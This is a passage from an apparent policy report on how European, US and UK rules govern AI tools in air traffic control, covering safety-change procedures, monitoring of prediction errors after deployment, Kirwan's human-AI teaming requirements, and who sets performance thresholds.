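An air traffic provider that wants to introduce an AI tool today must follow the existing rules in Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which govern changes to its "functional system", meaning its equipment, procedures and people. The provider must notify its authority of the planned change, identify the hazards, set safety criteria and argue that the changed system will meet them and continue to do so. It must also specify what it will monitor afterwards. The authority decides, based on the risk, whether to review the change before it takes effect.

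This regulation does not specifically address machine learning, but it covers the decision to drop a check. A provider that tells controllers they no longer have to compare aircraft by eye has changed a procedure and needs a safety assessment, even if the software is the same. The regulation's weakness is that it requires no notification when controllers gradually stop checking without being told to.

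Separate EU rules cover the equipment. Under Regulation 2023/1768, equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft generally needs a certificate from EASA, while less critical equipment needs only a declaration or statement that it complies. A conflict detector would probably need a certificate, and a traffic-flow management tool only a declaration or statement. EASA's *NPA 2025-10* (2025) proposes updates to the specifications used for these approvals.

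EASA's terms of reference for its AI rules list both regulations and the rules on controller licensing among those it intends to amend. Changes to licensing could matter as much as changes to software approval, for example if the new licensing rules required controllers to practise without the tool.

### Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring is the only part of the framework that can show whether the tool and the controllers using it still perform as they did in the tests. EASA suggests asking how a provider would detect falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. A provider's ability to detect these problems depends heavily on what it chooses to measure.

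Missed conflicts are a poor indicator of whether a detector's performance has declined. If a detector misses one conflict in 1,000, a sector with ten conflicts an hour will have about three misses in 300 hours. If the miss rate doubles, the sector will have about six, and chance can easily produce that difference. Most misses also go unrecorded because a controller resolves the conflict first.

Prediction errors are much easier to monitor because most flights provide a measurement. Suppose a climb predictor gives a range that should contain the true climb rate 90% of the time. In a batch of 1,000 climbs, about 100 should then fall outside the range. If the provider investigates whenever 120 or more do, about 2% of batches will cause a false alarm. If the true share of climbs outside the range rises to 15%, the provider will notice in more than 99% of batches. These percentages apply to independent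 errors. Real errors are less independent because an unusual wind affects many flights on the same day, so the provider would need a higher limit or batches that cover several weeks.

A fall in the quality of the tool's predictions is an early warning that it may be missing conflicts, although good predictions do not prove that it finds them all. The provider could also monitor the controllers, for example by measuring how often they inspect an alert before acting on it, because its safety argument depends on how they use the tool as well as on how the tool performs.

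### The United States and the United Kingdom

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, in a distinction similar to EASA's, separates "learned" AI, which developers stop changing before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change during use. It favours introducing AI step by step, starting with less risky uses, and building on existing safety requirements.

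The institutional difference may be more important. The FAA runs US air traffic control and also oversees its safety, through separate offices, while a European provider must satisfy an independent authority. The FAA's air traffic organisation assesses the risks of its own changes under an internal safety management system. These assessments can be rigorous, but outsiders have less evidence to judge them by when the agency does not publish them. The lawmakers who asked for SMART's safety evaluation had this problem.

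The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* sets out extra requirements for aircraft, on the grounds that current specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning. It draws on EASA's framework, including learning assurance. For air traffic control, the UK kept its own version of Regulation 2017/373 after leaving the EU, so NATS would have to make a safety argument for any Bluebird agent it wanted to use, whatever grade the agent achieved in Machine Basic Training.

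### Kirwan's requirements for human-AI teaming

Regulators' human-factors guidance is fairly general, so Barry Kirwan of Eurocontrol wrote more detailed requirements for designers. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) contains 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to an organisation's readiness to use the system. Kirwan wanted designers to be able to check each requirement against evidence of how the system performs.

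These requirements stem from the history of cockpit automation. After airliners gained computerised cockpit displays, automation contributed to a spate of accidents, and designers learned from them. Kirwan argues that AI is developing too quickly for the industry to rely on learning from accidents.

Conventional automation with stable inputs does exactly what its programmers specified, so training can teach people what to expect. Kirwan argues that training cannot enable a pilot to follow an AI assistant's calculations unless the assistant also explains them, and that people will reject its advice if they do not come to trust it. But trust that only makes people accept advice is not enough, as the experiments on complacency show.

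In one of Kirwan's cases, a digital assistant for remote towers carries out repetitive tasks unless the controller vetoes them. The controller must step in when something unusual happens, such as an aircraft abandoning its landing or failing to leave the runway, so testing the veto during normal traffic would reveal little. Designers need to know whether a controller who has watched the assistant work correctly for an hour still notices a task it should not carry out.

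Kirwan's list also covers areas that a regulator normally would not, such as staff competence and well-being, because these can affect whether people detect an AI's errors. The project that produced the requirements tried them on three of its own prototypes, two for cockpits and one for a tower. Design teams found them acceptable and useful at different stages of development, but this does not show that meeting more of the requirements leads to fewer errors.

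The EU's AI Act contains no general ban on large language models in safety-critical systems, although Kirwan states that EU law rules them out. According to mefby, EASA's new concept paper allows for them but strictly limits how critical their function can be.

### Who sets the thresholds

A requirement can be measurable without specifying what result is good enough. The table shows whether each of the main requirements, as EASA has described them, is measurable and whether it specifies an acceptable result. These judgements are not EASA's.

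| Requirement | How someone could measure it | Who proposes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in the declared domain | Share of correct outputs in each type of weather and traffic | Applicant |
| Representative data | Number of cases in each part of the domain, though the choice of parts is a judgement | Applicant |
| Robustness | Change in output after a stated disturbance | Applicant |
| Avoiding over-reliance | Share of planted errors that controllers accept | Applicant |
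| Override | Time a controller needs to notice a problem and take back the task | Applicant |
| Monitoring | Deviation from the chosen indicators | Applicant |
| No learning in service | Whether the model changes between approved versions | EASA |

Aviation rules limit how often some failures of a whole system may occur, but DO-178C does not give software a failure rate. It requires more thorough development and testing the worse the consequences of a failure would be, and learning assurance follows the same approach. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) therefore overstates the contrast when it criticises AI regulation for lacking verifiable risk thresholds and holds up aviation software as the better model.

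Regulators have good reasons to leave numerical limits open. An error of 500 feet per minute may be tolerable in a tool that gives a planner an early warning, but not in an agent that clears aircraft to climb past each other. The right limit also depends on how many of the tool's errors the controllers catch. Too strict a limit can raise costs for little benefit, as with the FAA's three-second outage limit.

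Applicants may choose a measure that suits their product. The US conflict probe, for instance, looked very reliable or very unreliable depending on whether harmless pairs of aircraft were counted. An authority without its own specialists might not notice how an applicant had counted, and two authorities could approve the same tool on different grounds.

EASA could reduce this risk by standardising how applicants measure performance, without setting universal limits. Every supplier of a conflict detector could report missed conflicts and the ratio of false to true alerts for the same types of traffic, and every provider could report the share of planted errors its controllers catch. Acceptable values would still depend on the sector and the task, but authorities could compare applications.
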